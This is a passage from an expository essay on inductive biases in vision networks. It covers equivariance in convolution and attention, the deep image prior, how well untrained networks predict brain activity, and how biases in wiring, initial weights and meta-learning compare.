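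*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of which values to keep, which is the same for every input. A method by Chaman and colleagues (2021), described in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026), makes this choice depend on the input. With a stride of 2 in both directions, there are four possible grids of values, and the layer can keep the one with the largest sum of squares. When the image moves by a pixel, the same values fall on a different grid, and the layer keeps that grid instead. In the row of zeros and ones, this rule would produce 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift.

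Pooling is also meant to make the output nearly invariant to small shifts. A function is invariant to a transformation if its output does not change when the input is transformed. The largest value in a group stays the same if it moves within the group, so later layers receive the information that a feature is present but not exactly where it is. If a network averages each feature map over all positions before its final layer, its label for the image is invariant to shifts, apart from the errors that borders and strides introduce.

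### Attention without positions

A vision transformer's attention step starts with one list of numbers for each patch. Let X be the table that has these lists as its rows. The network multiplies X by three learned tables of weights to produce queries Q, keys K and values V, and computes

Y = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Each entry of QKᵀ measures how well one patch's query matches another's key, and d is the length of the query and key lists. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for a patch is therefore the weighted average of all the values.

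Suppose the attention weights for patch A are 50% on itself, 30% on patch B and 20% on patch C, and the patches' values are 10, 20 and 40. The output for A is 5 + 6 + 8 = 19. If B and C swap places in the image, their weights stay the same because the weights depend on what the patches contain, so the output for A is still 19.

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves the general result. Let P be a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the rows of X. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, so the scores become PQKᵀPᵀ, which are the old scores with both rows and columns shuffled. Softmax works on each row separately, so if A is the table of proportions for the original image, the new table is PAPᵀ. The output is then

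Y′ = (PAPᵀ)(PV) = PAV = PY,

because PᵀP leaves everything where it was. Shuffling the patches shuffles the outputs in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance.

Attention without position information has a far larger symmetry than convolution, even though engineers often describe transformers as having weaker built-in biases than convolutional networks. It treats every ordering of the 196 patches alike, including those that turn a face into a jumble. Romero and Cordonnier (2020) point out in *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* that this symmetry includes quarter turns of the grid but limits what the layer can express. Adding a position embedding to each patch lets the network distinguish between arrangements.

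Self-attention's equivariance depends on how patch positions are encoded. An absolute embedding is unique to each position, so the network has to learn to recognise the same pattern separately at each one. A relative embedding depends only on the displacement from one patch to another, which does not change when both patches shift together. It therefore restores equivariance to translation, but not to every shuffle of the patches.

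### What a vision transformer still builds in

The original vision transformer (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*) uses absolute position embeddings that initially contain no information about the patches' two-dimensional positions. The model has to learn all the spatial relations between patches during training.

But the network still starts with some spatial structure. Cutting the image into square patches imposes some locality, because the first layer combines the 256 pixels of one patch directly, while pixels in different patches can interact only through attention. The first layer also uses the same weights for every patch, which makes it a convolution with a 16×16 filter and a stride of 16. In the version with 86 million weights, this layer uses about 590,000 weights to turn the 768 numbers of a colour patch into another 768 numbers. Giving each of the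 196 patches its own set would take about 116 million weights, more than the whole network has. Later layers also share their weights across patches.

In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) tested how much these features matter by training vision transformers on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. A network with learned position embeddings classified 82.8% of test images correctly, and one without position embeddings classified 81.2%. The second network could not distinguish an image from a shuffled version of its patches, so most of the information it needed must have come from inside the patches or from which patches occurred together.

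They then moved pixels into different patches, using the same rearrangement for every image. When almost every pixel had moved, accuracy fell to 57.6%. The rearrangement destroys no information, and a dense network would learn equally well from the scrambled images because its wiring doesn't distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones. The drop therefore shows how much the transformer depends on its patches.

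Nguyen and colleagues also removed locality by treating each pixel as a patch. On CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32 images in 100 classes, a small transformer reached 86.4% accuracy with single pixels and 83.7% with 2×2 patches. They conclude that locality is useful but not fundamental. The comparison somewhat favours single pixels, because the network then processes four times as many items and compares sixteen times as many pairs, but it does show that a transformer can learn well without locality. The single-pixel network still applied the same weights to every pixel, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that scrambling did so much damage because it also undermined this weight sharing.

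### Convolution as an infinitely strong prior

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe what convolution fixes in terms of a prior probability distribution over the weights of a dense layer. A weak prior spreads its probability widely and lets the data move the weights almost freely, while a strong prior concentrates its probability and has more influence on the final weights. An infinitely strong prior assigns zero probability to some weight values.

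A convolutional layer behaves like a dense layer whose prior allows only tables of weights in which every entry outside the window is zero and every window has the same nine entries. Any other table has a prior probability of zero, and because Bayes's rule multiplies by the prior probability, it stays at zero however well the table would fit the data.

The formula from the lamp example shows how this differs from a soft preference. Suppose a soft prior on the difference between corresponding weights in two windows has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.1, and the data alone would put the difference at 1. With few images and a noise of 1 in that figure, the estimate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 1), or about 0.01, so the windows share nearly the same weight. Ten thousand times as many images would cut the noise to 0.01 and raise the estimate to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001), or about 0.99, so the data would override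 the preference. Convolution sets the prior spread to zero, which keeps the estimate at 0 for any number of images.

*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) adds a soft preference for locality to vision transformers. The method traces several paths through the patches and multiplies the attention score for two patches by γ raised to the number of steps between them, averaged over the paths. With γ at 0.9, a distance of ten steps on one path gives a factor of about 0.35. Distant patches can still influence each other, but their contents have less effect on how attention is divided. Training can move γ towards 1, where the preference disappears.

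The added preference helped most when data were scarce. On a set of tasks with 1,000 training images each, it raised accuracy by up to 8.7% on a single task, while using it throughout training on ImageNet raised accuracy by at most 0.9%. This fits an earlier finding by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Transformers trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, but matched or overtook them after training on 14 million to 300 million images. A preference that suits the task partly substitutes for training data, and matters less as data accumulate.

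If the assumption behind a hard constraint is wrong, more data cannot correct it. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville warn that convolution and pooling can then prevent a network from fitting even its training images. For instance, pooling discards exact positions that some tasks need.

However, a hard constraint on the weights of one layer need not be a hard constraint on what the whole network can do. A single layer of 3×3 filters cannot compare opposite sides of an image, but a deep stack of them can, because each layer enlarges the region on which a unit depends. Similarly, zero padding lets a network respond differently to the same object in different places, even though each filter has the same weights everywhere. Locality and equivariance, which are strict for each filter, can therefore become tendencies in the whole network that training partly overrides.

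### From weights to functions

An architecture by itself determines only which functions a network can compute. If we also choose a probability distribution over its weights, such as the one used to initialize them randomly before training, we get a distribution over functions. The probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce it.

Two tiny networks show how the architecture shapes this distribution. The first multiplies its input by one weight, and the second multiplies its input by three weights in a row. Each weight is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both networks can compute the same two functions, one that returns the input and one that always returns 0. The first network computes each with a probability of 1/2. The second returns the input only if all three weights are 1, which has a probability of 1/8, so it computes the zero function with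 a probability of 7/8. The second architecture rules out neither function, but it favours the zero function by seven to one, and that ratio isn't stored as a number anywhere in it.

Network architectures favour some functions over others before training, and researchers have used this preference in untrained convolutional networks to restore damaged photographs. However, ordinary training does not update the initial distribution over functions by Bayes's rule, and it has biases of its own. For example, Arbel and colleagues report that training tends to find solutions with small weights.

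The idea of a distribution over functions also helps explain why neither type of network favours overhead light by design. If we turn all the weights of any convolutional network with symmetrical borders and no strides upside down, including the arrangement of its final layer, the new network gives an inverted disc the same output that the old one gave an upright disc. If the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, both networks are equally probable. A particular random network may happen to classify discs with a white top as bumps, but the architecture as a whole does not favour that classification over the opposite one. The same argument works for a vision transformer if we invert the weights within each patch and swap the position embeddings of the top and bottom rows.

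### The designer's prior and the network's

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville define a prior over weights as something that "encodes our beliefs about what models are reasonable". Those beliefs belong to people who build or study networks, so calling convolution a prior does not by itself mean that the network believes something. But their chapter also describes convolutional networks as having "the knowledge of spatial relationships hard-coded into them", and Arbel and colleagues similarly write of knowledge embedded in a model.

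Arbel and colleagues give an example that shows why such phrases need care. Fitting a straight line to data assumes that the relationship is straight. The fitted line has two numbers, its slope and its height at zero, and neither represents straightness. The person who chose a line may have believed the relationship was straight, or may only have wanted something simple.

The infinitely strong prior is likewise a distribution over the 1,048,576 weights of an imaginary dense layer. The actual layer has nine weights and contains neither the dense layer nor the distribution. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use the comparison to explain convolution, and note that implementing it literally would waste an enormous amount of computation. The prior is therefore part of the analyst's description, like the score a theorist could assign to patterns in Marr and Poggio's network.

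Some systems do encode a distribution over weights. The program that trains a Bayesian neural network can store a mean and a spread for each weight and combine them with the data. An engineer could change the stored spread and get different weights from the same images. This stored distribution is a much better candidate for a represented prior, although it most directly concerns the network's own weights. Candogan and colleagues' γ lies between the two cases. Like the number d in the parameter network, it is a single stored number that affects many attention scores, but it sets how the network combines patches, and there is no obvious value at which it would be true.

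Whether a prior is hard or soft therefore does not determine what the network represents. A designer could fix γ permanently so that no data could change it, and it would still do the same thing. The network with three weights has a soft preference for returning 0 but stores no statement of that preference. A constraint that no data can revise would fail Cummins's test for belief, but that test is stricter than most tests for representation.

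A prior over weights also differs in subject matter. It assigns probabilities to functions from images to outputs, whereas the prior about overhead light assigns probabilities to states of the world, and Marr and Poggio's uniqueness rule restricts which scenes can explain a pair of images. A prior over weights can therefore suit one task and not another even though the world stays the same. For example, averaging over all positions before a network's final layer suits the task of detecting whether a photograph contains a cat, but makes it very hard to tell whether the cat is in the left half. The restriction therefore can't be right or wrong about the photographs and the cats alone.

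Shared weights can be read as expressing a uniform prior over positions, but their equivariance does not establish that reading. An ideal observer who thought that cats were equally likely to appear anywhere, and looked the same wherever they appeared, would also shift its estimates when the image shifted. But if nine cats in ten appeared on the left, the uniform prior would be inaccurate, while the shared filters might still detect cats equally well on both sides. An engineer who knew about the imbalance could still choose these filters because they need fewer weights and fewer training images. To call the filters themselves inaccurate, one would have to show that they have the function of matching how often cats appear in each place, and their equivariance does not show that.

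## What untrained networks already do

A convolutional network with random weights has learned nothing, but its wiring is already better suited to photographs than to noise. The clearest evidence comes from *Deep Image Prior* (2017), in which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced a method for restoring damaged photographs. Restoration networks usually learn from a large collection of other photographs, but this method trains a network on the damaged image alone.

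### Restoring one photograph

The network is a generator, which turns a block of numbers into an image. Its input z is random noise that normally stays the same throughout. Its weights θ, about two million of them, also start as random numbers, so the first output looks nothing like the photograph. Training then changes the weights step by step to reduce

‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the output f_θ(z) and the damaged image x₀. After about two thousand steps, the experimenter stops and keeps the output as the restored image.

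If the network reduced this error to zero, it would reproduce the damage along with the photograph, and it has enough weights to come close. The method works because the network reproduces the photograph before the damage. In one test on an image with compression artefacts, the output was largely free of them after 2,400 steps but contained them by step 50,000.

Ulyanov and colleagues also compared how quickly the network could fit a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two than for the last two. Shuffling changes only where the pixels are, so the difference in speed between the original and shuffled photographs must come from how the pixels are arranged.

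On nine colour photographs with added noise, the method reduced the typical error from 25 brightness levels (on a scale of 0 to 255) to about 9. Averaging the outputs of late steps and of two runs reduced the error to about 7, slightly worse than the best hand-designed method in the comparison.

The method also enlarged small images to four times their width and height. On one standard test set, it scored 29.9 decibels (higher is better), compared with 28.4 for ordinary interpolation and 32.1 for a network trained on many photographs. Architecture therefore closed about 40% of the gap between interpolation and the trained network. Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect the method to fill in a missing part of a face, which would require knowledge of faces.

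### Why the noise comes last

*DeepRED* (2019) attributes the effect to the architecture together with early stopping. A generator with only two pixels shows how these can combine. It has two adjustable weights, a and b, and fixed wiring that blends them:

first pixel = 0.6a + 0.4b
second pixel = 0.4a + 0.6b.

This generator can produce any pair of brightnesses. Suppose both pixels should be 100, but noise has changed them to 110 and 90. Training starts with a and b at zero and uses a step size of 0.5 on half the squared error. Each step halves the remaining error in the pixels' average brightness but removes only 2% of the remaining error in their difference, because the blending cancels most of any difference between a and b. After five steps the output is about 98 and 96, which is closer to the clean image than the noisy target is. After 300 steps it is 110 and 90.

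A real generator has many layers and is not linear, but convolution blends neighbouring values in a similar way. Other designs can blend them without convolution, for example by enlarging a coarse grid and filling in the values between its points. *Deep Decoder* (2018) tested an untrained network without convolutions, which enlarged images about as well as the deep image prior and filled in missing regions almost as well. Convolution does not guarantee good results either. Ulyanov and colleagues found that deeper networks filled in missing regions better, but adding connections that skip layers made the results much worse.

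The network can produce almost any image, so its architecture imposes very little hard constraint. The useful preference for some images over others comes from the order in which training reaches them, and it disappears if training continues for long enough.

The weights contain nothing learned from other photographs, because the experimenter starts from random weights for each image. But Ulyanov and colleagues note that the results depend on settings such as the learning rate. An experimenter who picks the settings that work best on photographs puts some information about photographs into the procedure.

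### Predicting activity in visual cortex

If a network's wiring alone suits it to photographs, it might respond to them somewhat as a brain does even without training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks of dense layers. They greatly widened the last layer of each network, then used weighted sums of that layer's units to predict the activity of single neurons in monkeys and brain activity in people, which fMRI scans track through changes in the blood.

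Widening helped all three designs at least a little, but it helped the convolutional networks far more. Some of them rivalled AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, at predicting neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In people, the best ones came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the step that replaces negative sums with zero, or when they shuffled the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points.

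These comparisons show that convolutional wiring helps, but the predictions also depend on learning, because the researchers fitted weighted sums of the random units' outputs to brain recordings. A wide random layer provides many features for this fitting, and convolution makes more of them useful. According to ScienceBlog, a simple classifier trained on the best untrained network's features was far worse than AlexNet at recognising types of scene.

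The method of comparison also matters. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, reported that an untrained network resembled primary visual cortex more than a trained one did. For each pair of 720 photographs, Leutenegger measured how much the responses to the two photographs differed in the network and in the brain, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one, but it was 0.054 when the network's response to each photograph was replaced with a single number for the photograph's brightness.

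A follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), found that this ranking depended on how the analysis normalised the responses. Rescaling the network's units to a common average and spread put the trained network ahead by 0.011. The trained network was also ahead in two brain datasets when weighted sums of the units were used to predict the brain responses, though measures of brightness and contrast predicted them better than any of the networks. These networks were much smaller than Kazemian's and the comparison covered only the first cortical stage, so it does not overturn his results for later stages. It does show that a network can resemble early visual cortex because both respond to brightness and contrast.

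### Units for faces and numbers

Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) found face-selective units in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet with shuffled weights when they showed it faces and 15 other classes of image (*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*). Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reported such units in randomly initialised networks too (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*). These units shared many characteristics with face-selective neurons in monkeys and made it possible to detect faces. Baek and colleagues call this selectivity innate.

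Face selectivity may arise easily, however. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 43,264 units. If each unit were equally likely to respond most to any of the 16 classes, about 2,700 would respond most to faces. These preferences could also be reliable, because a random filter's weights stay the same across images and faces have similar layouts. A count of face-selective units therefore means little without counts for the other classes. The resemblance to monkey neurons is better evidence, but it does not show that the network treats anything as a face.

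Other units in untrained networks respond most to a particular number of items. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes a proposed mechanism in which such a unit adds the responses of units whose activity increases with the number of items and units whose activity decreases. For example, if one unit gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 for one to five dots and another gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, their sum is 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, which peaks at three dots.

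A unit can respond to number without starting from anything specific to number. More dots usually mean more edges, and *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that networks with only basic filters for fine detail are already good at telling different numbers of items apart.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* found that the preferred numbers of number-selective units in an untrained network clustered at the extremes of the range, with a third of the units preferring an empty display. Real neurons covered the middle of the range more evenly. The untrained units' responses also varied more than those of units in a network trained to recognise objects. Both networks therefore contain number-selective units, but training changes how these units encode number.

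### Learning from a random network

*Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately a linear probe, which classifies by weighted sums, could classify photographs from the activations of an untrained network. The small photographs came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so guessing would give 10%. The probe scored 39.02% on the raw pixels and 36.55% on the activations of an untrained VGG11, a convolutional network with random weights.

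An untrained network computes its activations from the pixels, so they cannot contain information about the image that the pixels lack. They can only make that information easier or harder to extract, depending on the method. When Sarnthein and colleagues classified each image by its 20 nearest neighbours, accuracy was 44.92% using activations from a randomly initialised VGG11 and 33.61% using the pixels. Such gains without training are one reason researchers compare probes of trained networks with untrained baselines.

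They then trained a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the random network, the teacher, on photographs without any labels. The student had the same architecture as the teacher and nearly identical initial weights. After this training, the linear probe scored 51.98% on the VGG11 student, well above both its teacher and the raw pixels. The table gives results for other networks, including ResNets (convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) and vision transformers (ViT).

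| Network | Random teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 36.55% | 51.98% |
| ResNet18 | 35.50% | 46.02% |
| ResNet50 | 19.69% | 27.53% |
| ViT-Tiny | 32.93% | 35.76% |
| ViT-Base | 41.71% | 44.38% |

The teacher had no knowledge of photographs to pass on, so the student improved because of how training on photographs changed it. Students trained on random noise did not improve. A VGG11 student trained on a different set of photographs still scored 52.45% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it had learned regularities common to many photographs.

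It is not clear why imitation has this effect. The student starts as a nearly perfect copy of its teacher and could have remained one, but training moves it to a different solution that gives better probe results. Sarnthein and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics of training.

Random ViT-Base outscores both the pixels and random VGG11, so the table does not show that convolution makes the classes easier for a linear probe to recover before training. The architectures differ more once their weights start to change. Imitation raises VGG11's score by about 15 percentage points and ViT-Tiny's by about 3. ResNet50 gains about 8 but still ends far below the pixels, so convolution does not guarantee a good result. The deep image prior also depends on how the architecture guides training, because its network is trained on the photograph being processed, though on no others.

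### Information about photographs, or only a good fit?

Ulyanov and colleagues write that the structure of a convolutional generator captures "a great deal of image statistics", which suggests that the untrained network already holds information about photographs. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) goes further and attributes "oriented edge representations" to untrained convolutional networks. But Ulyanov and colleagues also write that a network's structure has to "resonate" with its data. On this reading, the structure fits photographs without representing anything about them.

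Wiring chosen for a purpose can carry information about what it was chosen to fit. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an automated search that evolved convolutional architectures to match brain activity. With random weights, the resulting networks matched brain activity better than trained classification models did. Such a search puts information about brains into the wiring, even though the weights are random.

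Carrying information is only one of the five tests for content. The two-pixel generator also has an identifiable part, the 0.6 and 0.4 in its wiring, and changing them changes how strongly it smooths an image. So it might seem to store an assumption about how similar neighbouring pixels are.

The wiring alone does not determine an assumption about how similar neighbouring pixels are. After five steps, the generator reproduces about 10% of the difference between the two noisy pixels, and after 50 steps about 64%. A Bayesian who expected neighbouring pixels to be very similar might keep 10% of the difference, and one who expected them to differ more might keep 64%. The same wiring can match either prior, depending on when the experimenter stops. If anything here encodes how smooth photographs are, it is the wiring together with the stopping time, which is not part of the network.

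The key-and-lock reading therefore describes the deep image prior better. On this reading, no state of the network stands for the general smoothness of photographs, although the wiring may still carry information for someone who studies it.

### What could count as an error?

The restored image can misrepresent the sky, for example if the generator smooths away a faint star as though it were noise. But this is an error about one scene, like the fuel gauge's wrong reading on a hill, and not about photographs in general.

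In a world where most images resembled noise, the generator would fit them slowly and restore them badly. *DeepRED* suggests that the generator's success on photographs could be seen as a sign of the architecture's "correctness", but failure in this other world would show only that the architecture was unsuitable there, not that it was inaccurate. Even if a search had selected the architecture for a function, failing at that function would be an inaccuracy only if some part of the system stood for the regularity that the new world lacks.

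An engineer could have the program store an estimate of how much neighbouring pixels differ in photographs and use it to calculate when to stop training. That estimate could be too high or too low, and correcting it would change every later restoration.

When a face-selective unit in a random network responds to an electrical socket, it has not mistaken the socket for a face, because nothing has given the unit the function of detecting faces. "Face unit" is only the experimenter's label. But if someone trains a classifier to detect faces from the activity of such units, the combined system can mistake the socket for a face.

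The student that imitates a random teacher is harder to classify because photographs have shaped its weights, but its training rewarded it only for matching the teacher's outputs. A probe that reads the student's activations may mislabel a cat as a dog even when the student has reproduced its teacher's output perfectly.

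## The same bias in wiring, initial weights or training data

A network can favour combinations of nearby pixels because it has no connections between distant ones, because those connections start with a weight of zero, or because training has driven their weights towards zero. All three networks can produce exactly the same output on any image. Researchers have built each kind, so we can ask whether moving a bias from the wiring into the weights makes it something the network represents.

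### Turning a convolutional network into a dense one

An engineer can turn a convolutional layer into an equivalent dense one by copying the filter's weights into each output's window and setting all the other weights to zero. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) did this to a three-layer convolutional network that classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly after 150 epochs, or passes through the training images. They saved the network at several points during training, converted each saved version and trained it for another 100 epochs as a dense network. At conversion, the convolutional and dense networks produce the same output for every image. Further training can then change the zeros and make the copies of a filter differ from each other.

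A copy that d'Ascoli and colleagues converted before any training reached about 62.5% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for a dense network with ordinary random initial weights. Both networks had the same connections and were equally free to change them, so the difference came from their initial weights. Copies converted after about 20 epochs did best, slightly outperforming the convolutional network. The researchers conclude that convolution helps mainly early in training, when it steers the network away from solutions that fit the training images but do badly on new ones.

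The converted networks stayed mostly local although nothing forced them to. To measure this, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the norm of the weights outside the original windows (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of all the weights. This ratio never exceeded 8%, compared with about 97% for the ordinary dense network. Training on the same photographs did not make the ordinary network local, so the converted networks probably stayed local because they started that way.

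The few weights that grew outside the windows formed silhouettes of objects in the training photographs. They were useless for classification by themselves, but they improved the results when combined with the local filters.

### Local filters that emerge in training

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) measured how much each part of convolution contributes. A network with one convolutional layer and two dense layers reached 87.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 epochs. Removing weight sharing, so that each window had its own weights, reduced accuracy to 85.86%. Removing locality as well, by connecting every pixel to every unit in the first layer, reduced it to 78.63%, so locality mattered much more than weight sharing.

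Neyshabur then trained the dense version with a different rule. After the usual adjustment, each step also moves every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount, then sets any weight below a threshold to exactly zero. A weight stays nonzero only if training on the images keeps moving it away from zero. With this rule, the dense network reached 85.19% accuracy and its first-layer filters shrank to small neighbourhoods of pixels. The filters skipped some pixels within each neighbourhood, apparently because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information.

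The training rule favours few connections but does not mention position. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the filters would connect pixels that had been neighbours before the shuffle. The locality therefore came from the photographs, but only with the help of this rule. Under ordinary training, the filters of the same dense network covered the whole image, although nearby pixels had similar weights. A training rule can thus also contain an inductive bias. Neyshabur did not try to make the network learn weight sharing.

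Under special conditions, ordinary training is enough. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a dense network on artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. It had to decide whether the brightness of an image varied over short or long distances, and it was right more than 98% of the time. About half of its 100 hidden units, which lie between the pixels and the output, developed weights concentrated in a small region. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this concentration with

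Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²,

where the sums run over all of a unit's weights. The measure is 1/9 for a unit with nine equal weights and zeros elsewhere, and 1/784 for a unit with equal weights on all 784 pixels.

In similar experiments, the regions of different units were spread across the whole image, and the units' filters resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The dense network had therefore learned something close to weight sharing, although each unit had its own copy of the filter.

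Ingrosso and Goldt also trained the network on control images that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels as the original images but no sharp edges. The local filters disappeared, and the units developed wave-like patterns across the whole image. Within each set of images, the statistics were the same at every position, so that symmetry alone does not produce local filters. In this task, the local filters depended on structure that correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture.

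These experiments show that training data can produce the pattern engineers build into convolutional networks, but they do not show that photographs usually produce it. Ingrosso and Goldt note that dense networks trained to classify ordinary images do not develop convolutional structure without special training methods.

### Transformers that start out local

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, gave a vision transformer a local start that training could undo. Each attention layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. In ConViT, a head divides its attention according to

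(1 − g) × attention by content + g × attention by position,

where training adjusts g separately for each head. Initially g is about 0.73, and in a layer with nine heads, the position term of each head points to a different patch in a 3×3 neighbourhood. The layer therefore starts out working much like a convolution over patches.

ConViT's advantage over a comparable ordinary transformer was largest with little training data. With 5% of ImageNet's training images, ConViT classified 47.8% of test images correctly, while the ordinary transformer classified 34.8% correctly. With all the training images, the figures were 81.4% and 79.9%.

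During training, the average g fell in every layer that used it. It reached zero in layers 6 to 10, but some heads in the first five layers kept relying on position. At the end, ConViT's attention was still more local than the ordinary transformer's, so its local start had a lasting effect. The ordinary transformer also became more local in its first few epochs, before its upper layers began attending to distant patches again. Training on photographs therefore encouraged some locality even in a network that did not start with it.

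ConViT does not isolate the effect of initial weights, because it also adds a position term to the wiring. In a slightly larger model, adding this term without a local start or adjustable g raised accuracy on the full ImageNet from 79.1% to 81.6%, and adding those two raised it to 82.2%. With a tenth of the images, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 54.6% with the term alone and to 59.7% with all three, so the local start and adjustable g mattered more when data were scarce.

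Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, changed a transformer's initial weights but not its wiring. In transformers already trained on ImageNet, they noticed that the product of a head's query and key weight matrices often looked like noise plus a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They used a formula to give new networks this pattern from the start, along with a similar pattern for the value weights.

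The pattern makes the attention score for two patches roughly proportional to

(x₁ + p₁) · (x₂ + p₂),

where x₁ and x₂ describe the contents of the patches and p₁ and p₂ are their position embeddings. If the contents are unrelated, the terms that contain them average out to zero and leave p₁ · p₂. Trockman and Kolter used wave-like embeddings, for which this product is larger when the patches are close together. They say that their method may therefore bias attention towards nearby patches, although they did not set out to imitate convolution.

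The new initial weights raised a small transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.07% to 90.78%. On ImageNet, they added about 0.5 to 4 percentage points, depending on the network and the training recipe. Trockman and Kolter also tried copying the attention weights and position embeddings from a trained transformer, which gave 91.15% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.38% for the formula in the same set of tests. Initial weights set by a handwritten formula can therefore work as well as those copied from a network trained on over a million photographs.

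Others have copied convolution more directly. For example, *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) initializes attention as random convolution filters, which it describes as turning an architectural bias into an initialization bias.

### Learning the initial weights

Engineers can use a second training process to find the initial weights instead of writing them by hand. In this process, called meta-learning, a network trains on many related tasks so that it will learn the next one quickly. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to test whether very different architectures can acquire the same bias, in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*.

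Their method, Meta-SGD, gives the network a few labelled examples of a task and lets it take one learning step:

new weights = initial weights − learning rates × gradient.

The gradient gives the direction in which the error on those examples rises fastest. The method then measures the new weights' error on other examples of the same task and adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to reduce it. After thousands of rounds, one step from the initial weights should greatly reduce the error on a new task of the same kind.

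Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 models of four types: dense networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, which read their input in sequence and keep a memory of earlier input. They tried 16 sizes of each type, used held-out tasks to choose the best size, and repeated the process ten times. For comparison, they trained the same networks from random weights, with up to 200 ordinary learning steps.

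In the first task, networks had to learn a rule such as "red and not striped" from pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. Given five examples, the randomly initialised networks scored between 63.5% and 71.7% after 200 steps, while the meta-learned networks scored between 82.3% and 85.8% after one step. The gap between the best and worst architectures therefore shrank from 8.2 to 3.5 percentage points with meta-learning, and from 6.7 to 1.1 when the networks were given ten examples.

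In the second task, networks saw noisy remainders for 20 numbers below 100 and had to predict the remainders of other numbers for the same divisor. Meta-learning used odd divisors and the test used even ones. When the numbers were shown as images, the average squared errors of the randomly initialised networks after ten steps ranged from 8.8 for the transformer to 35.4 for the convolutional network. After meta-learning, they ranged from 0.9 for the LSTM to 2.5 for the transformer. Bencomo and colleagues report that architectures that do well from random weights also tend to benefit more from meta-learning, but the transformer went from best to worst on this image version of the task.

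When meta-learning used divisors up to 20 and the test used 21 to 40, every architecture failed. With 20 examples in image form, the meta-learned networks had errors between 62 and 89, while the randomly initialised ones had errors between 49 and 60 after ten steps. The bias that had helped an LSTM on familiar divisors now led to wrong predictions, as it kept producing curves like those from its earlier tasks even when the examples clearly indicated a different curve.

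The third task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Networks saw five examples of each of 20 characters and then had to classify new examples by character, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The test alphabets were new to the networks.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned on all 30 training alphabets | Meta-learned on 12 ancient alphabets |
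|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning on all the training alphabets reduced the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from about 62 points to 5, while its lead over the LSTM grew slightly, from 65 points to 69. When meta-learning used only ancient alphabets, the transformer trailed the convolutional network by 34 points. The convolutional network's performance fell much less, presumably because its wiring supplied spatial assumptions that the others had to learn from the practice tasks.

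Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network must generalise far beyond its practice tasks. The experiments support this for some pairs of architectures, but they do not isolate the initial weights, because Meta-SGD also learns a learning rate for each weight. In a model with a single weight w and an error of (w − t)² / 2, a learning rate of 1 reaches the correct value t in one step from any starting value. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the learned rates.

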